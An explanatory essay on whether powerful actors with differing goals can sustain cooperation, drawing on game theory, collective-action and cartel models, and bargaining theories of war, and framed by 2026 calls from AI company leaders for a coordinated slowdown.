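# Can Powerful Agents with Different Goals Stay Coordinated? Theory, Experiments and the Historical Record

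## What the question is and what would answer it

Economists, political scientists and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study how powerful actors with different goals coordinate. Examples of such actors include great powers facing a common enemy, firms that could raise their prices together, and generals who share power in a dictatorship. Each member of these groups would gain from acting with the others but has reason to fear what they might do. Such groups often miss gains available to every member, but they may still harm outsiders.

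Four rival AI companies ran into the difficulty in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed about an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI soon after noon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind by evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

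Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, observed that no company wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not exploit the pause. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of AI companies, made the same point about countries as well as firms. Even discussing a slowdown carried legal risk. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covered an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown at their customers' expense. Six companies still signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House on 29 September, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Two months later Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January, as *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz,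 2026) reported. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral.

The general question is how often powerful agents with different goals act together when all of them would gain, how long they keep it up, and whether their failures to coordinate really limit what they can do.

### Three games

A coordination failure is an outcome that every member of a group likes less than another they could have reached together. Defection means breaking an agreement, or failing to cooperate, for one's own gain. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has three simple models of how coordination failures happen. Each has two players, A and B, who choose at the same time and cannot make binding agreements. The tables list A's payoff first and B's second, with 4 the best result and 1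 the worst.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting gets A 4 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. The result is a Nash equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines as an outcome where nobody would have gained by changing only their own move.

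Changing the payoffs helps here, but trust does not, because the surer A is that B will cooperate, the surer A is of profiting from defecting. If the payoffs are amounts of money, a fine of more than 1 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice in every case. Players who expect to meet again can supply the penalty themselves by answering defection with defection, though Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, added that they must then be able to tell cooperation from defection. An agreement is self-enforcing when, without an outside enforcer, each member keeps it because breaking it would leave that member worse off.

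The same temptation in a larger group produces a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if somebody provides a shared benefit, but each member gains more if others provide it. Taking a share without contributing is called free-riding.

The Stag Hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who hold their positions together will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Each hunter would rather stay if he can rely on the others to do the same. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used the game to explain why states fail to reach goals they share.

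| Stag Hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Joint hunting is everyone's first choice, and it is a Nash equilibrium. Chasing rabbits is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who expects the others to chase rabbits does better to chase them too. Each hunter's best choice therefore depends on how likely the others are to cooperate. With the payoffs above, A should cooperate only if B is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. In a party of ten, where a single deserter ruins the hunt, A needs at least an even chance that all nine companions stay. If they decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be at least about 93 per cent likely to stay.

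The confidence A needs also depends on how badly A fares if let down. Jervis pointed out that a person who will starve without food that day is likely to take the rabbit, however much he trusts his colleagues. If A's payoff when let down falls from 1 to −5, the confidence A needs in a single partner rises from one half to seven eighths.

Inspection and clear signals of intent therefore help in a Stag Hunt, and so does limiting the losses of anyone whose partners don't cooperate. Jervis gave the example of a plan to guarantee white residents of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, a fair price for their property if they left. The guarantee made them more likely to stay, because nobody had to rush to leave before the others. Jervis called their situation a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, but people who would all stay as long as most of the others stayed are in a Stag Hunt.

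It can be hard to tell the two games apart. Jervis quoted a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that a British line alone would give Britain an advantage, that a Russian line alone would give Russia one, and that two lines would cancel out at great expense. He recommended building. Jervis noted that he never considered what would happen if neither side built, so his reasoning doesn't show which game Britain was in. It was in a Stag Hunt if it preferred no railways to having the only one, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma if it preferred having the only one.

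The same question applies to the AI companies. Martin described their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. But if each company would prefer a general slowdown to a race it might win, the game is a Stag Hunt, and reliable inspection might be enough. Amodei's proposal that outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's, would suit that case well. If each company would rather race while the others hold back, inspectors can expose defection, but somebody must also penalize it. Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, publicly doubted the companies' sincerity and dared them to slow down without waiting for the government.

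In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash, which is the worst result for both.

| Chicken | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A holds firm | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks it more likely than not that B will yield, A does best to hold firm. Confidence in the other side's moderation, which leads players to cooperate in a Stag Hunt, can therefore cause a crash here. If the players have no way to settle who should yield, in equilibrium each holds firm half the time, and they collide in one meeting out of four. They can avoid this with a rule about who yields, such as taking turns or following a referee whom both accept. The rule needs no enforcer, because a player who knows that the other will hold firm gets 2 by yielding and only 1 by holding firm.

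Disputes over shares often look like this. OPEC+ joins the oil exporters' organisation OPEC with Russia and other producers, and its members limit output to support the price. In November 2026 they failed to agree on how to set their quotas for 2027. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, reported that a review had put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, that Iraq thought the figure too low, and that Iraq had warned it might leave unless its quota rose. They are playing Chicken if a break-up would hurt Iraq and the others more than giving way would, but not if Iraq would be better off outside, because then its threat to leave is not a bluff.

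These games are simplified models, and some theorists think they are poor ones. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and that theorists need better accounts of how agreements hold without an enforcer. The objection has force because real actors bargain over terms, deal with each other repeatedly and often misjudge what the other side wants. Still, the games show that cooperation can fail for different reasons, so knowing that it failed does not explain why.

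### What counts as success

Success in coordination can mean three things. Joint action means members of a group act together for a shared gain, including against outsiders. Internal peace means they settle their own disputes without damaging conflict. Endurance is how long either of these lasts.

A group can act jointly while its members disagree. The United Arab Emirates left OPEC+ in May 2026, after decades in OPEC, and the dispute over quotas continued. Yet three months later, Vindobona's *OPEC+'s First Big Test Following the UAE's Withdrawal* (2026) described the remaining alliance as surprisingly capable of acting. Even the failed meeting in November left the current output targets in place.

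Internal peace can also exist with little joint action. After the Napoleonic Wars, Austria wanted the great powers to regulate most disputes in Europe together, and claimed a right to interfere in weaker states to suppress revolution. Britain, which was safer because of the sea, rejected the claim and favoured a looser arrangement, as Jervis recounted. The great powers did not agree on a common programme, but they fought no war with one another for almost four decades.

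Whether coordination lasts is a separate question. Jervis, in *From Balance to Concert*, found that concerts, in which great powers manage their affairs jointly, tend to arise after large wars against a state that sought to dominate the rest. If such a war creates the incentive to cooperate, the incentive may well fade as memories of the war do.

How long a group must stay coordinated depends on what it is trying to do. Companies profit from a price-fixing agreement only while it lasts, but an alliance that collapses after six months may already have conquered a country, and the conquest can outlast the alliance.

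### When failure is a real limit

Every group wastes some opportunities. The difficulty of coordinating is a real limit on a group's power only if it passes three tests.

A group fails to coordinate only if it regularly misses gains it could have had. One failed meeting proves little, and a missed deal counts as a loss only if some available deal would have left every member better off.

The loss must persist even when the actors are more skilled. If experienced negotiators or better monitoring make the failures disappear, incompetence caused them, and more capable actors would avoid them.

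The loss must also stop the group from dominating others. A group may pass the other two tests and still fail this one. Suppose two allies have a strength of 10 each and face an outsider with a strength of 8. If quarrels waste 40 per cent of their joint strength, the allies still have 12 and win. The quarrels protect the outsider only if they waste more than 60 per cent.

### The two opening positions

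On one view, capable actors will find a way to cooperate because they benefit from it. Any coordination failure forgoes gains that all the members could share, and the more capable they are, the more likely they are to notice this and devise inspections, penalties or a division of the proceeds that secures those gains. Jervis observed that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would each give up the power to defect if the others did too, so they have a common interest in creating an enforcer. Amodei, in a passage quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), pointed to Cold War treaties in which strong and deeply hostile states capped missile numbers while each kept its deterrent.

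The opposing view is that powerful agents with different goals become rivals. A strong partner can do more damage by cheating, and a partner with alien values would use a victory in worse ways. Jervis stressed that leaders who sincerely want the present arrangement to last cannot bind themselves or their successors to it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that everyone would accept fails because someone will later have reason to break it and cannot rule that out now. Agreement is even harder when each side has private information, meaning facts about its strength or willingness to fight that others cannot check. In the bargaining theory of war, these two obstacles are main reasons why states fight when a settlement would have left both better off. Defensive precautions can also alarm others. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy threatened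 every country with a coast or colonies.

Jervis's analysis suggests that strength can either help or hinder cooperation. A state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see, so it can risk trusting others. He expected a world of large states to suffer less from the lack of a common authority than a world of small ones. But a state so strong that a breakdown in cooperation would do it little harm has few reasons to cooperate, and its weaker neighbours will arm. The effect of strength therefore depends largely on whether it mainly protects its owner or mainly threatens others.

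The dispute matters because people might rely on rivalry between several powerful AI systems for protection, or on cooperation between them for peace. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether such systems would coordinate better than humans do.

Each kind of evidence on this question has its own weakness. Game theory shows what follows from a set of payoffs, but not which payoffs real actors face. Arguments about agents more capable than today's can't yet be tested. Laboratory experiments give clean comparisons, but usually involve small stakes and people with no power to lose. Records of price-fixing cartels suffer from a selection effect, because they mostly cover cartels that got caught. Alliances and great-power wars are few, and no two are alike. Ruling elites hide their bargains, and colonial conquerors often had advantages that could make up for their quarrels. Tests of AI agents,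 systems that take actions over many steps towards a goal, mostly use artificial tasks, and the models change faster than researchers can study them.

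## Theory: shared benefits and repeated dealings

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argued that people with a common interest often will not act on it, even if they are all rational and agree on what they want. Social scientists had long assumed that they would. A member who provides a shared benefit alone bears the whole cost but receives only part of the gain, so it will do this only if its part of the gain is greater than the cost.

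Suppose a benefit is worth 100 to a group and costs 30, so that a member gains by paying for it alone only if their share is more than 30 per cent. Four equal members would get 25 each, so none of them will pay, and the group forgoes a net gain of 70. If one member's share is 40 and the other three have 20 each, the largest pays and comes out 10 ahead, while the others free-ride. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he added that no moral conclusion follows.

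Small groups have an advantage for the same reason. Three equal members would gain 33 each, so any one of them would rather pay than go without. But each would prefer that another member pay, so they are in a game of Chicken. Olson's rule identifies groups in which someone has a reason to pay, but it doesn't predict who will pay.

Even a group that provides the benefit usually provides too little of it. Suppose the unequal group could spend another 30 on an extension worth 50 to its members in total. The largest member would gain only 20, so it would not buy the extension alone. Olson showed that members will buy the right amount only if they split the cost of each addition in the same proportions as its benefits. The largest member would then pay 12 and gain 20, the others would each pay 6 and gain 10, and all four would want the extension.

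The four equal members are a harder case. None will pay alone, but any two could pay 15 each and come out 10 ahead. A member has reason to pay only if it expects the plan to collapse without its share. Olson concluded that theory cannot determine what a group like this will do. Most groups of great powers or large firms are this intermediate size. In a very large group, where nobody notices whether one member pays, Olson expected nobody to contribute without compulsion or a separate reward for doing so.

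The kind of benefit matters as well as the size of the group. An alliance can often protect one more country at little cost to its existing members, so it welcomes recruits and can tolerate a few that contribute nothing. A price-fixing cartel is more fragile because its members hold back output to raise the price, and a firm that stays outside can expand until it has taken the sales they gave up. Unless the outsider's costs rise steeply as it grows, the cartel needs every firm in the market. Olson pointed out that each firm can then hold out for a larger share before joining, and that if all of them try this, the cartel may never form.

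### Large and small allies

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied the argument to military spending. They imagined two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that would each, if alone, buy defence until another unit was worth less to it than it cost. As allies, they share whatever either one buys. Big Atlantis still wants as much as before, which is more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. In a more realistic version, free protection leaves the small ally better off and it spends some of the saving on defence, but the large ally still bears a larger share of the cost than of the benefit.

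The large ally's strength doesn't help it bargain for a fairer split. If Big Atlantis threatens to disarm, the threat is hard to believe because it would be giving up something it values more than its partner does.

Spending figures for NATO, the Western military alliance, fitted this account loosely. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5 per cent, Denmark 3.3 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between economic size and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share, 7.7 per cent, while its troops were fighting the independence movement in Angola.

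Olson and Zeckhauser had better evidence from the alliance's shared pipelines and supply depots. Members paid for these by negotiated percentages, so each bore only part of the cost of any addition. Smaller economies paid a larger share of their income for these facilities, with a correlation of −0.54 between the size of the economy and the share paid. The same countries behaved differently under a different rule for sharing costs, as the theory predicts. But the test is imperfect because the facilities were in continental Europe and brought their hosts income as well as security.

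The free-riding has limits. In an all-out war, a country may want all the defence it can get, and Britain kept up its own war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American strength grew. Allies that distrust one another may also arm more heavily, because each wants some forces for its own purposes. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that quarrels can leave an alliance less well coordinated but with larger forces. An outsider therefore can't count on its enemies' disunity for protection.

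If large members provide shared benefits and small ones free-ride, cooperation between states might depend on one dominant power, or hegemon. Political scientists built hegemonic stability theory on this idea in the 1970s, mainly to explain open trade. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) objected that the theory assumes the other states cannot act collectively. If they can, a few strong states may cooperate without a leader. In his models, a hegemon's decline could even leave the group better off, with a fairer division of the gains.

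The earlier example shows how that can happen. While the leader has a stake of 40, it pays for the basic benefit, nobody buys the extension, and the four members end up with 10, 20, 20 and 20. Suppose the leader declines until all four have equal stakes. They get nothing if they fail to cooperate, but if they split the cost of both the benefit and the extension, each pays 15 for gains of 37.50 and keeps 22.50, more than any of them had before.

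Gowa, a defender of the older theory, replied in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989) that the critics had overstated their case. Stone, Slantchev and London, in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, later combined Olson's model with repeated dealings and found that participation generally rises as a hegemon weakens. Cooperation among equals depends on whether they can hold one another to their bargain, which they cannot do in Olson's model because each member decides only once.

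### How patience supports cooperation

The threat of later retaliation deters defection more strongly when the discount factor is higher. This is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff next period is worth today. At 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now. Impatience and doubt that the relationship will last both lower the discount factor.

According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough and the game has no known last round, almost any average result they could produce together can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest result the others could force on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a player who always defects is sure of at least 2 per round. Steady cooperation gives each player 3, so it can be an equilibrium between patient players.

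Much worse arrangements are possible too. Suppose B always cooperates, while A defects in two rounds out of every five. A averages 3.4 and B only 2.2. B accepts this if refusing would bring permanent mutual defection, which would give B an average of only 2. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. The folk theorem therefore shows that rivals can sometimes cooperate without an enforcer, but it gives no reason to expect that they will, or that the terms will be decent.

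It is possible to work out how patient the players must be. Take *n* firms that sell the same product. If they all charge the monopoly price, they earn a total profit of M each period, and each gets M/*n*. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes every customer and earns almost the whole of M. After one period the others notice and cut their prices to cost for good, so that nobody makes a profit again. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the agreement is worth

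M/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = M / (*n*(1 − δ)).

Cheating is worth M. A firm keeps the agreement if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Adding a firm reduces each firm's share of the monopoly profit, but the profit a firm can make by cheating stays the same.

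If the cheat goes unnoticed for *k* periods, it collects M in each of them, which is worth M(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) in all. The condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The last column below turns this into calendar time for firms that discount future profits at 10 per cent a year.

| Firms | Discount factor needed if cheating pays for one period | If it pays for three periods | Longest that cheating can go unnoticed |
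|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 7.3 years |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.1 years |

At ordinary interest rates, then, impatience seldom stops a cartel in this model. If firms could always catch a cheat within a month, more than a hundred of them could sustain the monopoly price. Real cartels of that size are hard to imagine, which suggests that the model's weak points are its assumptions that members always detect cheating, always punish it and have already agreed on their shares.

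Unequal shares make cooperation harder to sustain. A firm with a fraction *s* of the profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − *s* to keep cooperating. The firm with the smallest share is therefore the first to be tempted to defect, just as the smallest member of Olson's groups has the least reason to contribute. A firm with a tenth of the market needs a discount factor of at least 0.9, even if it has only one rival.

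### When bad luck looks like cheating

Firms often can't see what their rivals produce or charge. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter published a model in which each firm sees only the market price. A low price may mean that a firm has secretly sold too much or that demand has fallen. The firms agree to hold back output until the price drops below a trigger level, then to compete for a fixed number of periods, and then to start again.

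If the terms are right, no firm in the model ever cheats, yet price wars still break out. The firms know that only weak demand can have pushed the price down, but they must start a price war anyway, because if they did not respond to low prices, each would start to sell more in secret. If demand is weak enough to set off a price war in one cooperative period out of 20, and each war lasts ten periods, the firms will spend a third of their time in price wars.

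The firms can shorten the price wars or lower the price that triggers them, but only as far as the threat still deters cheating. Better reasoning would not help, because the firms already reason perfectly, but if each could check the others' sales, they would no longer need to punish bad luck.

In this model, a price war can be part of how a cartel works and does not necessarily mark its end. Counting every price war in the historical record as a collapse therefore underestimates how long cartels last.

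### When members would rather forgive

A threat of permanent punishment is also weak because carrying it out hurts the innocent as well as the guilty. Once someone has cheated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 in every later round when they could get 3. They would both gain by calling the cheating a mistake and starting again. But if each expects the other to agree to that, a cheater loses little and the threat deters nobody. The problem gets worse the more easily the members can talk and strike new deals.

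One solution is a punishment that benefits the victim. After A cheats, A must cooperate for one round while B defects, and then both return to cooperation. B gets 4 in that round, more than cooperation would pay, so B has no reason to waive the punishment. A accepts a payoff of 1 because refusing would only postpone the punishment. With the payoffs used here, this works for any discount factor of 0.5 or more, so it requires no more patience than permanent punishment does.

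Price-fixing firms can't copy this directly. They might order the cheat to stop selling for a time while the others keep charging the monopoly price, but the cheat could undercut them again and take the whole market. To stop the cheat, they would have to lower their own prices, which would also give them a reason to forgive. Whether a group can make believable threats therefore depends on whether it can hurt the offender in a way that leaves the other members better off.

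### Why a long future can delay agreement

The folk theorem allows many possible agreements, and the players will not all prefer the same one. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that states must therefore first agree on terms and then make each other keep them. A long future together helps states enforce an agreement but can make it harder to reach one.

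In his model two states choose between two deals. Both deals beat having none, but each state prefers a different one, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give way. If both deals are enforceable and the states do not settle at once, the expected delay is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

Here *x* − *y* is how much more a state gets each year from its preferred deal, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what the two states lose each year without a deal, and *r* is the annual discount rate, which is lower for more patient states. The yearly benefit that the deal divides is set at 1. Suppose the preferred deal is worth 1 more a year and each state loses 5 a year without a deal. The average delay is then one year at a discount rate of 10 per cent, two years at 5 per cent and ten years at 1 per cent. A more patient state gains more from good terms, because it values future years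 more, and it minds the wait less.

In this model, however, patient states do not waste a larger share of the gains than impatient ones. The delay in the example destroys about one eleventh of the discounted value of agreement at every discount rate, because states that care about the distant future hardly mind losing a few years at the start. Delay matters more when the group is racing an outsider, because allies that spend ten years settling their terms may lose the war in the meantime, no matter how patient they are.

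Fearon found several cases that fit. Governments often agree quickly on temporary measures, such as joint intervention to steady a currency, but Russia and Japan have failed for decades to settle their dispute over the Kuril Islands. In the Kennedy Round of world trade talks, negotiators made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American delegation's authority to sign expired. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up that bargaining power for little in return. Fearon read this as a decision to put up with a costly arms race in the hope that the Soviet Union would yield first.

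These cases illustrate the argument but don't test it. Territory differs from currency intervention in many ways besides how long a settlement will last, and Fearon himself noted that leaders' discount rates are very hard to measure.

The available cases also give a distorted picture of which problem matters more. Studies of negotiations usually find governments arguing about terms and seldom worrying that others will cheat. Fearon attributed part of this to a selection effect. States that expect that they can't enforce any deal don't negotiate seriously, so the negotiations on record are mostly those where enforcement looked manageable. Before reconnaissance satellites, for instance, the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and American officials insisted that arms control was unenforceable without inspections. Serious talks in the early 1960s produced a ban on atmospheric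 nuclear tests, which each side could monitor from a distance.

Fearon's result also depends on there being only two deals on offer. In standard models where each side knows the other's position and can propose any split, the two sides agree at once, however patient they are. They may still delay when neither knows how badly the other needs a deal, because holding out is then a way for each side to prove that it can wait. If a larger group can go ahead without a stubborn member, the risk of exclusion makes that member more eager to settle. A cartel that needs every producer can't make this threat, but France and Germany repeatedly raised the prospect of a separate arrangement when talks with Britain stalled during the negotiations over Europe's single market.

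### When retaliation may be impossible

All of these models assume that a betrayed player survives to retaliate. Fearon observed that this assumption fails in civil wars, where a faction that gains control of the state may use it to destroy or permanently weaken its opponents.

A small change to the price-fixing example shows how much rests on the assumption. Let there be two firms, and suppose that a firm that cheats has a probability *q* of driving its rival out of business at once and keeping the whole monopoly profit for ever. If the rival survives, permanent punishment follows as before. Keeping the agreement is worth M/(2(1 − δ)), and cheating is now worth M + *q*δM/(1 − δ), so the agreement holds only if

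δ(1 − *q*) ≥ 1/2.

When *q* is zero, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough. When *q* is one quarter, the firms need 0.67. When *q* is one half, they need a discount factor of 1, which means they value the future as much as the present. Above one half, no discount factor is high enough. Caring about the future normally strengthens the threat of punishment, but here it also makes the permanent prize more attractive.

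The models also assume that relative power stays fixed. If an agreement would make one partner stronger, the other may refuse it, even though both would benefit today, because it may be unable to punish that partner later. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) drops both assumptions. In its model, three members of an authoritarian regime divide the spoils of office according to their power, and any one or two of them can try to remove a rival by force. Two members may join forces against the third even though both foresee that they will turn on each other if they win.

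## Theory: shifting power and unstable coalitions

Fighting harms both sides, so two rivals would both do better by agreeing in advance to divide the stakes roughly as a fight would have. Wars, price wars and purges happen anyway. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what could stop leaders who understand the benefits of a settlement from reaching one. Wars probably happen in part because leaders misjudge the harm or leave others to suffer it, but he set these causes aside to find out whether war could happen without them.

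In his example, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each more than that. More generally, suppose the stakes are worth 1, A would beat B with probability *p*, and fighting costs A *c*₁ and B *c*₂. Both then prefer any deal that gives A between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. This range is wider when fighting costs more.

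Two familiar explanations of war therefore leave the puzzle unsolved. The lack of a world government explains why nobody stops a war, but not why states would choose such a destructive way to settle a dispute. A state that expects to gain from war will reject the present terms, but this doesn't explain why its opponent fails to offer better ones.

### Bluffing and bad estimates

One answer is private information. If both players in the example are certain they will win, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. Fearon pointed out that rational people with the same facts should reach the same estimate, so at least one side must know something the other doesn't. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has reasons to mislead the other.

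Suppose A knows that the odds are even and that a fight would cost it $20. It doesn't know whether a fight would cost B $5 or $40, and thinks the two equally likely. If A demands $55, B accepts in either case, because fighting is worth at most $45 to B. If A demands $90, B accepts only if its costs are high. A then gets $90 half the time and an expected $30 from fighting the other half, which averages $60. A therefore does better to demand $90 and accept an even chance of war. Asking B about its costs wouldn't help, because B would say they were low whatever the truth.

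In Fearon's model, talk alone changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. B can convince A only by doing something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops, and such actions can themselves make war more likely. In July 1914, Russia warned German leaders that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but they expected Russia to bluster and gave the warning little weight. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe mere claims about Japanese strength, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it might have lost the advantage.

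In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argued that private information explains long wars poorly. After a few years, the two sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength and determination, yet many wars continue. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten.

Powell also thought that explaining the 1930s by private information gave an odd reading of events. In the standard models, a state that knows exactly what would satisfy its opponent always prefers to concede it, because peace avoids the losses of war. Britain instead made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and became readier to fight as it grew surer. Hitler may have attacked Poland in 1939 hoping that Britain would stay out, but he launched the air offensive of 1940 because Britain was standing firm. Better information might therefore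 have delayed the war without preventing it. Powell acknowledged that this is a judgement about events that never happened.

### Stakes that nobody can divide

Fearon considered a second answer, that some prizes can't be split, but thought it weaker. Two princes can't both be king of Spain, and a dispute over that throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. But rivals can usually compensate the loser with money or concessions elsewhere, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war.

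Powell went further and argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, one has a 70% chance of winning a war, and war would destroy a tenth of the territory's value. Fighting is worth 63 to the stronger state and 27 to the weaker. A lottery for the territory with the same odds is worth 70 and 30, so both should prefer it. But the loser of the lottery can refuse to hand over the territory and fight for it instead.

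### When power is about to shift

Fearon described several situations in which rivals know everything about each other and still can't trust a deal. In one, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave each other alone than fight openly. Future dealings deter neither of them, because a dead man can't retaliate. States face the same problem if striking first raises their chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from war, measured as a share of the stakes. Suppose each side would lose 0.1 of the stakes' value by fighting, and a state wins with probability 0.65 when it attacks but 0.35 when attacked. The gap of 0.3 exceeds the combined losses of 0.2, so however the stakes are divided, at least one side gains by striking first. Fearon doubted that advantages this large often cause wars by themselves. In July 1914, European leaders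 strongly believed that striking first was an advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then.

Fearon thought preventive war was more common. A declining state may attack a rising rival to avoid the terms it would have to accept once the rival is stronger, even if it never expects the rival to attack. Before 1914, German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press its interests in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. Fearon thought this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

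A concession can also shift power. In 1939 Stalin demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

Powell argued that all these cases share the same mechanism. A side that is weak now but about to become strong must persuade its opponent not to attack, partly by promising future concessions that it will no longer want to make once it is strong. Holding back from a first strike also shifts power, because it gives the opponent the chance to strike.

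A simple version shows how large a shift it takes. Two sides divide a flow of benefits worth 1 in each period, and both have a discount factor of δ. If they fight, the winner takes the whole flow for ever, but the war permanently destroys a share *c* of it. The declining side would win with probability *p* now and with a lower probability *q* in every later period. Fighting now is worth

*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − δ)

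to the declining side. If it keeps the peace, the rising side can give it at most the whole flow in the first period, which is 1. After that, the rising side offers just enough to prevent a war, so the declining side gets what fighting would then be worth. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + δ*q*(1 − *c*) / (1 − δ).

The declining side fights if the first amount is greater than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

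(1 − *c*)(*p* − δ*q*) > 1 − δ.

Let δ be 0.9, *c* be 0.1 and *p* be 0.7. If the declining side's chance of winning will fall to 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.387 and the right-hand side is 0.1, so the declining side fights. War gives it 6.3, while the best peace it can count on gives it 3.43. Both sides would prefer a permanent split of 65 to 35, which would be worth 6.5 to the declining side and 3.5 to the rising side, which gets only 2.7 from war. But after one period the rising side could cut the declining side's share from 65 per cent to 27 per cent, and the declining side would do no better by fighting.

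If the odds will fall only to 0.66, the left-hand side is 0.095, just under 0.1, and peace holds. The speed of the fall also matters. A fall from 0.7 to 0.3 in a single step leads to war, but if the same fall happens in ten equal steps, the rising side can keep the peace by giving its partner about 95 per cent of the flow in the first period and gradually less after that.

### How patience can destroy a deal

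Patience makes agreements easier to enforce in repeated games with fixed power, but harder to reach in the model above. When δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, even the fall to 0.66 leads to war, because the left-hand side is 0.042 and the right-hand side is only 0.01. The rising side can offer generous terms for one period, but a patient partner cares much less about that period than about the weaker position that follows.

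In the model, patience can lead to war only if power shifts. If power stays fixed, *q* equals *p* and the condition for war becomes (1 − *c*)*p* > 1, which is impossible.

How much harm patience does also depends on who sets the terms after the shift. The calculation above lets the rising side do so and keep everything that peace saves. In Powell's main version the declining side makes the offers and keeps those savings, which cushions its fall. It then fights only if

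(1 − *c*)(*p* − δ*q*) > 1 − δ + δ*c*.

The table compares the two versions when war destroys a tenth of the flow and the declining side starts with odds of 0.7.

| Odds fall to | Discount factor | Rising side sets later terms | Declining side sets later terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.90 | Peace | Peace |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | War | Peace |
| 0.56 | 0.90 | War | Peace |
| 0.56 | 0.99 | War | War |
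| 0.30 | 0.90 | War | War |
| 0.30 | 0.99 | War | War |

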